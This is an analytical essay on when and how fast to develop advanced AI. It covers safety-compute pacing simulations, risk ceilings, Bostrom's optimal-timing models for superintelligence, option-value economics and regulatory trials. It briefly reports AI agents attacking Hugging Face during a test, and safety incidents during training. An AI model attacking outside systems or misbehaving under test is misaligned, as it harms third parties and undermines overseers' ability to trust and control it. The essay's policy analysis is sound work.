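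The two positions are closer than they look, because Gan's month 0 is already late by most people's standards. Month 0 is when the Automated Coder arrives, which members of the AI Futures Project expect, at the median, between 2027 and 2030. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin at about that point. Some members think beginning today would clearly be good, and others think it would be neutral or slightly good. The group disputes how Gan's baseline spreads a limited amount of delay over the takeoff that follows.

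The belief that time is worth more later can also support going faster now. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a reconstruction of OpenAI's reasoning by two outsiders, recommends giving up time before takeoff to get more time during it. This works only if moving faster early makes takeoff slower, and a company that hurries has no guarantee of getting the time back.

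Gan's baseline and the case for slowing late differ in several assumptions. One is how much more productive safety research becomes as models improve. If it became ten or a hundred times as productive, waiting would look much better than it does in the table above. A second is whether more computing power speeds up safety research. In the baseline, only the share of computing power devoted to safety matters, so a company with eight times as many chips learns no faster. A third is whether the danger ends with takeoff. If it continues, knowledge gained at the last moment can still reduce risk for a long time afterward.

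Gan tested these assumptions on the group's own proposals, setting each rule so that it delayed no level of capability by more than 12 months. The numbers are the percentage points each rule took off the 75 percent risk, so a negative number means the rule raised the risk.

| Assumption about safety | Minimum compute shares | 12-month pause with safety work | Monthly limit on hazard | Old models only for AI research |
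|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.6 | 54.8 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| Research half as productive | 34.7 | 35.0 | −20.8 | −6.4 |
| Research becomes three times as productive | 63.2 | 55.3 | 65.0 | 18.9 |
| Research speeds up with total computing power | 70.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 36.0 |
| Danger continues after takeoff | 64.3 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 29.8 |

Of the policies here, the monthly limit on hazard is closest to the one the group favours. At baseline it does badly because it doesn't slow anyone down until about month 13, and then it keeps the company just below the limit, with a dangerous model, for many months. If research becomes more productive during takeoff, or speeds up with total computing power, it becomes the best rule in the table. Its effect also varies the most, from raising the risk by 21 points to cutting it by 74. Rules that move computing power into safety research early cut the risk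 in every row, which is a good reason to prefer them while nobody knows which row's assumptions are true.

The baseline row also shows a mismatch in the calibration. The group's 40 percent was a guess about what a limit on risk would achieve. Gan treated that policy as an early pause and used the 40 percent to estimate how productive safety research is. When he then simulated a limit on hazard with that productivity, the risk fell only to about 64 percent. Either research is more productive than he assumed, or the group's policy works in ways his simulation leaves out.

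The second explanation seems at least partly right. In the simulation, a company near the risk limit can only slow down and move computers to safety work, while its current model keeps running. The AI Futures Project expects companies under a risk limit to choose safer designs, pay for better monitoring, and withdraw a model that they catch misbehaving. If a company switches off its most dangerous model and does safety research with a safer one, w falls and a late pause adds much less risk. But the company also loses the strong research assistant that made late time so valuable. The case for slowing late is strongest if models become useful for safety research well before they become dangerous.

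Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that people need enough time at each stage of development to make sure the next stage won't destroy them, even if AIs do most of the alignment work. This is a reason to spread the time out when safety knowledge goes out of date. If every generation needs its own safety research, a year spent entirely on the first will leave the last badly understood.

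A reply to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* suggests pausing first to find out whether alignment research stalls without stronger models. If it does, companies can resume and increase capabilities slowly. A company that can delay for only a year can't use the same months for both the pause and the slowdown. But in Gan's four cases, using the whole year at once never did more than about 3 points worse than using it at the best date, so this plan is better than it first appears.

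The AI Futures Project also gives practical reasons to start pacing early. A government that plans to wait for the Automated Coder milestone may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether the milestone has arrived when AI passes a more dangerous one. Starting earlier also sets a precedent and gives regulators practice. The group therefore wants moderate pacing to begin now as a trial, even though it thinks pacing will be most valuable later.

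### Why a risk ceiling and a deadline can conflict

Governments that slow development are likely to want promises about both risk and delay. A risk ceiling caps the hazard in any month, and a deadline limits how late any new capability may arrive, so that a foreign rival can't overtake. Gan sets the deadline at 12 months because the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States. Takeoff may then last at most 18 + 12 = 30 months. His ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each.

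Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. A hazard can be larger than 1 because it is a rate. If it stayed at 2.82 for a whole month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 94 percent. Safety research has to reduce the hazard 57-fold, or about 5.8 halvings, to bring it down to 0.0492.

Research can only go so fast. In the scenario, a company normally uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety. If it used all of it, research would speed up by a factor of only 2.74, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and the rest has diminishing returns. At that maximum speed, each halving takes 2.9 months, and 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2 months. The general rule is

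T ≥ ln(h/c) / (a × m × 2.74)

where T is the length of takeoff in months, h is the final model's state hazard without safety knowledge, c is the ceiling, and a is the true productivity of safety research as a multiple of the fitted value. With a at 1, the 17.2 months fit easily into the 30 available. With a at 0.5, the minimum becomes 34.4 months, which doesn't fit. The two promises are compatible only if a is at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57.

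If productivity is below that level, the company can't produce the required knowledge in time, whatever order it does the work in. The government has to raise the ceiling, extend the deadline, or make the final model less dangerous. The lower starting risks in the earlier table don't change this, because Gan lowered the ceiling in proportion. If the government kept the ceiling at 0.0492 while the true risk was only 5 percent, the ceiling would be much easier to meet.

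A government that commits to a ceiling on risk cannot be sure how long AI will be delayed. If research is half as productive as assumed and full-speed risk is still 75 percent, keeping to the ceiling would delay AI by 25 months. If research is a quarter as productive, the delay would be 52 months. If the government instead fixes the shares of computing power, the dates stay the same but the risk varies.

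The ceiling also restricts when a pause can start. A company can't undo a breach by pausing afterward. In the case where the best start was month 9.2, a 12-month pause followed by development with the usual safety effort can't meet the 0.0492 ceiling from any starting date. Even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months to meet it. With a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, only starts between months 13.5 and 15.8 work. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting knowledge, and later ones begin after the company has exceeded the ceiling.

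A monthly ceiling also doesn't ensure much safety overall. A hazard of 0.0492 in each of 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. A company that reaches the ceiling in the final months will usually be far below it earlier, so the real total should be much lower, but the ceiling does not guarantee that as a limit on cumulative hazard would.

### Learn, then replay

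Gan also constructs a policy he calls learn-then-replay, which can keep both promises. As soon as the Automated Coder arrives, the company stops capability research and puts all its computing power into safety for up to 12 months. It then follows the development path it would have followed at full speed, with every milestone delayed by the length of the pause.

The second phase is cheap because computing power keeps growing. Let K(t) be a company's total computing power at month t, growing at rate G, and let x₀ be the share that normally goes to capability research. A company that starts τ months late can match the full-speed company's research computing at every stage u with a smaller share:

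x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

Gan calls this the replay identity. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. Capability research that would have taken half of the company's computing power takes one eighth a year later. The other seven eighths can keep doing safety research while development continues.

If all of that spare capacity goes to safety, both of the policy's promises hold as long as research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At 0.69, the remaining risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the original full-speed scenario. At the fitted productivity, it is 2 percent. The threshold is higher than 0.57 because the company also has to develop the models, and each advance adds step hazard to the state hazard. Nobody yet knows whether some other policy could succeed when productivity is between 0.57 and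 0.69 times the assumed level.

These figures depend on early lessons keeping their value. If half of those lessons lose their value during takeoff, the policy works only if research is at least about 1.07 times as productive as assumed, so it fails at the fitted value. If research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and all the lessons keep their value, the requirement drops slightly, to 0.64.

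### What customers give up

In the safest version of learn-then-replay, customers get no service for 30 months. Gan measures their loss by the quantity and quality of AI services they would have received at full speed. Companies can reduce the loss by pausing for less time or by leaving customers some of the spare computing power, but they then need more productive research to keep the ceiling.

| Version of learn-then-replay | Productivity needed | Risk left at the fitted productivity | Two-year services lost | Five-year services lost |
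|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of learning, all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| Cheapest version that works at the fitted productivity, 7.5 months of learning | 1.00 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |
| 12 months of learning, then the usual 5 percent for safety | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |

The difference between the first two rows is the loss caused by not knowing how productive safety research is. Better evidence could spare customers the loss of about 9 percent of five years' services. The five-year losses look small because AI services grow enormously in this scenario, and most of their value arrives after takeoff ends. If takeoff at full speed took 36 months, customers would lose 43 percent of five years' services under the safest version, because they would get nothing until month 48.

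Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the company does. That is hard to believe of a company that turns away every customer for two and a half years, since it would have little revenue to buy chips with. Without that growth, the replay is no longer cheap. Governments or very patient investors would have to pay for the computers, or the company would have to use a version that keeps some customers.

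A company can also do more safety research without delaying anything. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies a rule that moves computing power from customers to safety, most heavily at the start of takeoff, while capability research continues at full speed. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have had during takeoff. The risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower. A long pause lowers the risk much more, but under this rule the company keeps its full lead over a rival.

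That computing power can come from capability research instead of from customers. Gan calculates that if research already uses more than about 64 percent of the total, cutting research harms customers less than cutting their share would, for the same reduction in hazard. According to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers.

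## What delay costs people who are alive now

People who die waiting for advanced AI lose far more from delay than customers who wait longer for AI services. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from disease and old age, and a sufficiently capable AI might prevent a large share of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk of extinction people alive today should accept for that chance. Superintelligence here means, roughly, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything. He compares launching it to bypass surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will soon die without it.

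### Launch now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could advance medicine enough to hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once.

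If x is the probability that the launch goes wrong, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The break-even risk is even higher if life after a successful launch is also better.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
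| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The bottom row is for a superintelligence that adds only 20 years to people's lives. Its break-even risk of 33 percent is still well above the medians of 5 to 10 percent in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, so the result doesn't depend on anyone living for a millennium. But it assumes that the alternative is never building superintelligence, and few people who want to slow AI down would describe the choice that way. Delay is closer to postponing an operation for a year to get a better surgeon than to refusing the operation.

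### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom therefore lets the launch happen at any time t. Safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. Expected remaining life is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 (2.5 percent) before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The starting risk is p₀, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. If the risk falls 10 percent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

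Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule. People should launch as soon as the risk of catastrophe falls to

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The second column below comes from this rule, and the delays come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
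| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If researchers can cut the risk by 90 percent a year, it is worth waiting until the risk falls to 1 percent, which takes less than two years. If they can cut it by only 1 percent a year, a year's wait lowers a 50 percent risk to 49.5 percent, while 2.5 percent of people in the model die. Waiting achieves so little in that case that they might as well launch now. Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily. The longest delay in the basic model is 58 years, for a 99 percent risk that shrinks by 0.1 percent a year.

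The case for launching immediately at 50 percent risk therefore depends mostly on pessimism about safety research. Someone who thinks the research is going badly might prefer to change how it is done before taking a risk that large with everyone's life.

The model also seems to overstate how many people die during a short delay. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, because that produces a life expectancy of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of a population of around eight billion. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, a death rate of 0.8 percent means waiting until the risk is about 6 percent instead of 19 percent. From a starting risk of 50 percent, that takes 19 years instead of 9.4. The death rate among people now living will rise as they age, so the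 right rate probably lies between 0.8 and 2.5 percent.

### What later years are worth

The calculations so far have given a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Many people care less about later years, and Bostrom represents this with a discount rate of 3 percent a year. At that rate, the 1,400 years people could expect after a successful launch are worth about 33 years of undiscounted life, and the 40 years they already have are worth about 18. A successful launch then offers less than twice what people have, rather than 35 times, and the break-even risk in the original now-or-never choice drops from 97 percent to 44 percent.

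If life after the launch is also twice as good, the potential gain is larger still. People may also value each extra year of life less than the one before. Most do, if they would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The table adds these assumptions one at a time, with risk falling by 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Delay if risk starts at 20% | 50% | 80% |
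|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also, each extra year is worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These changes move the best delay by only a few years, but they matter much more when safety progress is slow. With an 80 percent starting risk that falls by 1 percent a year, discounting alone lengthens the best delay from 14 years to 76. Bostrom's results are fairly stable, as he says, but only if we assume that safety research will go reasonably well.

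A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the best delay, depending on how much better life is after the launch. If life is no better, impatient people should wait longer, because they care less about the centuries they might gain. But if it is much better, they want it to start soon. With a 50 percent starting risk and 10 percent yearly progress, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years if quality of life stays the same, and shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if quality doubles.

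However good the future might be, there is a limit to how much risk it can justify taking today. If the future is so valuable that life before the launch hardly matters, the aim is to reach that future alive, and waiting can improve the odds. With a 3 percent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, waiting is better whenever the risk is above about 34 percent, even if the future is infinitely valuable.

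The value of extra years is different from the value of extra income. Economists expect advanced AI to raise incomes, and the next dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. Charles Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma* considers how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as income rises, which economists call the curvature of the utility function.

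An invented example shows why. Suppose that a year of life at today's income is worth six times that income to the person living it, and that AI would permanently raise incomes but carry a one-time risk of extinction. In one case, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, while in the other, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| Rise in income | Highest acceptable risk if each doubling adds the same | Highest acceptable risk if each doubling adds half as much |
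|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 1,000 times | 53% | 14% |

In the second case, even unlimited wealth can't justify a risk above 14 percent, because people soon run out of things worth buying. Extra years of life keep their value better, so when Jones allows AI to lower death rates too, his planner tolerates much more risk. The argument for haste therefore depends heavily on AI's medical benefits. Someone who expects superintelligence to make people rich but not much healthier should accept far less risk.

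### Priority for the worse off

People's remaining life expectancy varies widely around the 40-year average. Under the launch rule above, with a 50 percent starting risk and 10 percent yearly progress, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to wait about four months, and someone who expects another 60 years, nearly 13 years. People who are old, ill or miserable have less to lose from a bad launch, and the old and the ill may not survive a long delay.

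Many moral views give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, an idea philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this weighting favours an earlier launch. He finds that people in poor countries have somewhat fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, which counts against the objection that poor countries can wait because their populations are young.

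One view of fairness instead favors a long delay. It holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little, so old people have already had their share of life, while an early launch could deprive young people of theirs. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. If sick people that age value their time so highly, healthy ones would presumably value it more.

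A larger gap in the argument is its assumption that the worse off would receive the treatments. Anyone who bears the risk of extinction but never gets the longer life is worse off for the launch, however small the risk. Bostrom sets aside the question of who gains most, but a prioritarian can't, since the poor are the most likely to miss out.

### Moving fast and then pausing

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety work may not progress evenly. Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, from a possible pause between having AGI and deploying it widely. Researchers can learn more once they can test the real system and use it in their work, so he assumes that safety work progresses rapidly when AGI arrives and then slows.

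In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5 percent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years, and 2 percent after that. The first 16 months with AGI cut the risk by almost half, about as much as 13 years of work at the pre-AGI rate. The table gives the best policy under all the assumptions about discounting and quality of life above. In the last column, people can also speed up the development of AGI by as much as they like.

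| Risk if launched today | Best pause after AGI arrives | Launch date if AGI takes five years | Best launch date if AGI can come sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 5.3 years from now | 3.6 months from now |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 5.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 7.2 years | 7.2 years |

He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. If the starting risk is 50 percent and development can't go faster, the risk at launch is about 20 percent. Hurrying lets people launch five years earlier, but at a risk of about 26 percent, because they have skipped five years of safety work. If the starting risk is 80 percent, it is better to keep those five years of safety work.

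The advice depends on the burst of progress, which nobody has observed. It also assumes that the danger comes at launch, although the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during training and testing. If AGI is dangerous even in a laboratory, pausing with a finished system has the same drawback as a late pause in Gan's value-of-a-month formula. Bostrom allows for some of this by doubling the ordinary death rate once AGI exists. In the five-year scenario, that shortens the best pause from 9.4 months to 3.6 months if the starting risk is 20 percent, and from 2.2 years to 1.3 years if it is 80 percent.

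He also tries a version in which nobody knows the starting risk but researchers can test the system as they improve it. A very dangerous system usually fails the tests, while a system with a 10 percent risk looks much like one with a 20 percent risk. The best plan is then to launch when enough tests have gone well, rather than on a fixed date. In the five-year scenario, this delays the launch by almost two years on average and lowers the risk from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, testing brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk. Testing helps only if a company that has promised its investors a product is willing to act on a bad result.

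### Life extension without superintelligence

The argument for haste loses much of its strength, as Bostrom accepts, if people can live longer without superintelligence. If the death rate dropped to one in 1,400 as soon as AGI arrived, the best pause in the five-year scenario would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 for a starting risk of 50 percent. For a starting risk of 80 percent, it would grow from 2.2 years to 7.4, or to 22 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent. Even before any such breakthrough, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years.

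Critics object that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He tries many rates of safety progress, but in his main tables he in effect assumes there is no chance of a medical breakthrough before launch. A person of 30 can expect to live through another 50 years of medical research. Even a modest chance that it succeeds would reduce how much they lose by waiting, though it would do little for someone of 85.

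He replied to readers that progress against ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He gave no probability for this, but he counts the possibility as another reason to pause late, after weaker AI has had time to help medicine. Amodei hopes that AI will soon cure most major diseases. If companies can get those cures from models that are safe to use, that hope gives them less reason to hurry towards more dangerous ones.

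### Counting future generations

All these calculations count only people who already exist, so they give no weight to the later generations that extinction would prevent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that judging the best timing, all things considered, would require factors it leaves out. In reply to critics, its author said that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more complicated view. He also points out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future.

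That describes public budgets fairly, but people can care less about future people and still care whether there are any. Many people want their grandchildren to grow up and humanity to continue. Bostrom concludes that love of family roughly cancels out, since the old would wait for the sake of the young and the young would hurry for the sake of the old. This may settle how long families would like to wait for a treatment, but it doesn't account for the wish that humanity survive.

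Even a limited concern for the future can make a longer wait acceptable. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, with no discounting. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 6 percent instead of 19.

Bostrom notes that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 20 percent chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 20 percent of people. Most of us would call the certain deaths mass murder. They may feel worse because some people bear the whole loss, whereas everyone faces the same odds in the gamble. But the certain deaths also leave survivors who can rebuild, so someone who cares about the future should prefer that outcome to the gamble.

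An older model makes humanity's survival the goal. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom summarises, Binder weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against a background hazard, here the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. If A(t) is the chance that a system launched at time t is safe, the best time to launch is when

A′(t)/A(t) = μ

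where μ is the background hazard. As long as safety work raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion each year than μ, humanity gains by waiting. When the rate of improvement has fallen to μ, it is time to launch.

If risk falls at a constant rate r, the rule is to launch once it reaches μ/(μ + r), where μ is humanity's background hazard. The rule for existing people is nearly the same, but uses their death rate instead of μ. That rate is much higher, so the answers are very different. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a 10 percent yearly fall in risk, humanity should wait until the risk is about 0.9 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes 38 years, compared with 9.4 when only existing people count. By the same rule, a government that put its own chance of destruction at 1 percent a year would accept a launch risk of about 9 percent, so it could reasonably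 launch long before doing so was in humanity's interest.

Bostrom himself went further in favour of patience in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which he describes as showing that even very long delays in technology can in theory be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. This is because extinction would destroy a future that could be very long. If civilisation could last another 100 million years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a million expected years, while a century's delay would use up only 100.

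For future generations, the strongest reason to hurry is that delay leaves humanity exposed to other dangers that superintelligence might help to prevent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each extra year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. Drawing on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, it puts the risk per century at one in 10,000 from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes, and at one in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. Together, these risks add only a few thousandths of a percentage point per year of delay, far less than the one point that a year of research removes, so these figures strongly favor delay.

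New technologies are a more serious worry. Synthetic biology, for example, might eventually allow a small group to cause a global catastrophe, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats this as the best argument for speeding up superintelligence. But if each year of delay lets alignment research lower AI risk by one percentage point, speeding up makes sense only if such technologies carry an existential risk of more than about 1 percent a year, or 63 percent over a century. The one-point figure is also a guess. If alignment research lowered the risk by only a tenth of a point each year, a background risk of about 0.1 percent a year would be enough to make delay a mistake.

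## Whether to act before the evidence is in

Every argument for delay so far assumes that people learn while they wait. Governments must also decide whether to make rules before that learning is finished. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advisers from 30 countries, called this the evidence dilemma. Rules based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. But a government that waits for strong evidence may find that AI capabilities have jumped and it can no longer prevent harm. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, except that with AI, governments may have only months to resolve it.

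### What waiting for information is worth

In 1974, economists worked out how to value this kind of delay. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered natural areas that developers could permanently destroy, such as an old forest. Developers who leave the forest standing can still cut it down later. If new information may arrive, keeping that choice open has a value, which economists call the option value. In the same year, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible option too often.

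Suppose that a company is ready to deploy an AI system (all the numbers are invented). With probability 0.9 the system is safe and worth 10 to society. With probability 0.1 it is dangerous and does 60 units of harm that nobody can undo. On average, deploying now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

Now suppose that a year of testing would show for certain whether the system is dangerous, and that society would lose 3 of the 10 units by waiting. The company would then deploy only a safe system, so waiting is worth

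0.9 × (10 − 3) = 6.3

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor approving the system today because it mistakenly compares the value of deploying now, which is 3, only with the value of never deploying, which is 0. The company could also deploy later.

The answer changes if the company can undo the harm. If it could withdraw a dangerous system at a total loss of 20, deploying now would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and waiting would be a mistake. In this example, waiting is better only if the loss from a dangerous system is more than 27.

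Waiting a year is also worthwhile only if people learn something during it. If they learned nothing, the company would face the same gamble for a smaller gain, and waiting would be worth only 0.3. If the tests catch a dangerous system with probability q and never flag a safe one, waiting is worth 0.3 + 6q, which beats deploying now only if q is above 45 percent. A regulator who orders a delay should therefore have some idea of how likely the tests are to catch a dangerous system.

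### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists who have applied this reasoning to AI disagree about how fast people should adopt it, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn of it through the passage of time alone. In their model, any sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that makes output grow faster. A disaster may occur, in which the technology turns out to have harmful uses across many sectors. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back. They give the example of schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

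A sector should switch once

extra output from switching > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which a coming disaster strikes, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Each quiet year is mildly good news and lowers μ, so more sectors can switch, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

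In the numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, a coming disaster takes an average of 20 years to strike, and η is one half. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The formula then gives these shares of sectors that should be using the technology.

| Years | Probability that a disaster is coming | Share using it if it adds 0.6 points to yearly growth | Share if it adds 1.8 points |
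|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The better technology takes longer to spread, for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's power, so a fast-growing technology does more harm in the sectors that can't get rid of it. And when benefits will keep growing for a very long time, a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them.

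These decades come largely from the assumption that a disaster would take 20 years to appear. If it took two years on average, every sector could switch within 13 years under the same formula. The model also treats AI as a single technology that builds up a safety record. But developers replace their models every few months, and ten years without a disaster from one generation may be little evidence that the next is safe. If so, μ could rise again with each new generation, and neither column of the table would be a good guide.

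Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harms come to light only when people use AI. (This is Joshua Gans, not the Li Gan of the earlier sections.) His model has two periods. The more widely people use AI in the first, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second, and if everyone uses it they are certain to. If they can stop using it when harm appears, universal use is better than none when

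b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

Here b is the benefit of AI in each period, d is the damage if it is harmful, μ is the probability that it is harmful, and δ is the weight on the second period. The first two terms are the average result of the first period. The last term is the benefit of continuing if no harm appears. The second period has no damage term because people who have found harm will have stopped.

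The next table shows how widely people should use AI in the first period according to his model. It uses invented values of 1 for the benefit, 5 for the damage and 0.9 for δ.

| Probability that AI is harmful | If people can't learn | If they learn by use and can stop | If they learn by use but can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 22% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
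| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 22 percent, using AI leads to a loss on average, but people should still try it because of what they may learn. At 15 percent, they expect AI to be beneficial, but if they can't reverse their choice, they should hold back somewhat, again because of what they may learn.

If laboratory tests can reveal the harm instead, nobody needs to adopt AI to learn about it, and the case for rapid adoption disappears. Gans thinks such tests work well for products like drugs and building materials, which behave in use much as they did in the test. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. For example, a short trial in a school might show that chatbots demotivate students, but miss the personal teaching the chatbots could provide later.

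His model suits the harms he mostly has in mind, such as misinformation and job losses. It can't justify risking extinction to learn, since there would be no second period in which to use what was learned. Learning from laboratory tests isn't safe either, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A regulator that requires testing before release also has to consider what could go wrong during the tests.

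### Trials and speed limits

A government can also allow limited use of an AI system at first. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) propose that a regulator either approve a system at once or limit it to a trial of a certain size. After the trial, the regulator would approve the system for everyone or withdraw it. More than 50 financial regulators already run something similar, following a 2015 British scheme that let companies try new products on a limited number of customers.

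The best size for the trial, up to a maximum of κ, is

n = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

where N is the population, κ is the number of users that guarantees an informative result, and α describes how much information a small trial provides (the lower it is, the more a small trial reveals). Λ is the expected benefit of the information divided by the expected loss from giving one more person access. Suppose that N is 1 million, κ is 100,000, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.1. The trial should then have 25,000 users, with a 50 percent chance of an informative result. A developer that ignores harm to other people sees a higher Λ. If it sees 0.2, it will want to run the trial on 100,000.

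Economists usually suggest taxing a harm like this instead of setting limits. Guerreiro and colleagues show why that is hard when developers are more optimistic than everyone else. A developer that expects no harm also expects to pay no tax on it, so it releases the system anyway. The regulator could charge in advance and correct for the developer's optimism, but it would have to know what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to lower their tax.

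The two-step policy assumes that a trial can reveal the danger, that the regulator can reverse a release, and that harm rises with the number of users. In the earlier example, suppose only use can reveal the danger, and the company deploys to a tenth of its users for a year before deciding about the rest. If harm is proportional to use, the plan is worth 0.9 × (1 + 6.3) − 0.1 × 6, or about 6, twice as much as deploying to everyone. If one user could cause the full 60 units of harm, the plan is worth only about 0.6. Small trials therefore protect well against a chatbot that misleads people, but poorly against a model that could help a single customer build a biological weapon.

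In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo allow for learning both by waiting and by developing the technology. Development is risky because nobody can undo it, but waiting delays benefits that people want soon. Holding back now keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology proves too dangerous. They recommend a speed limit that the regulator adjusts as it learns.

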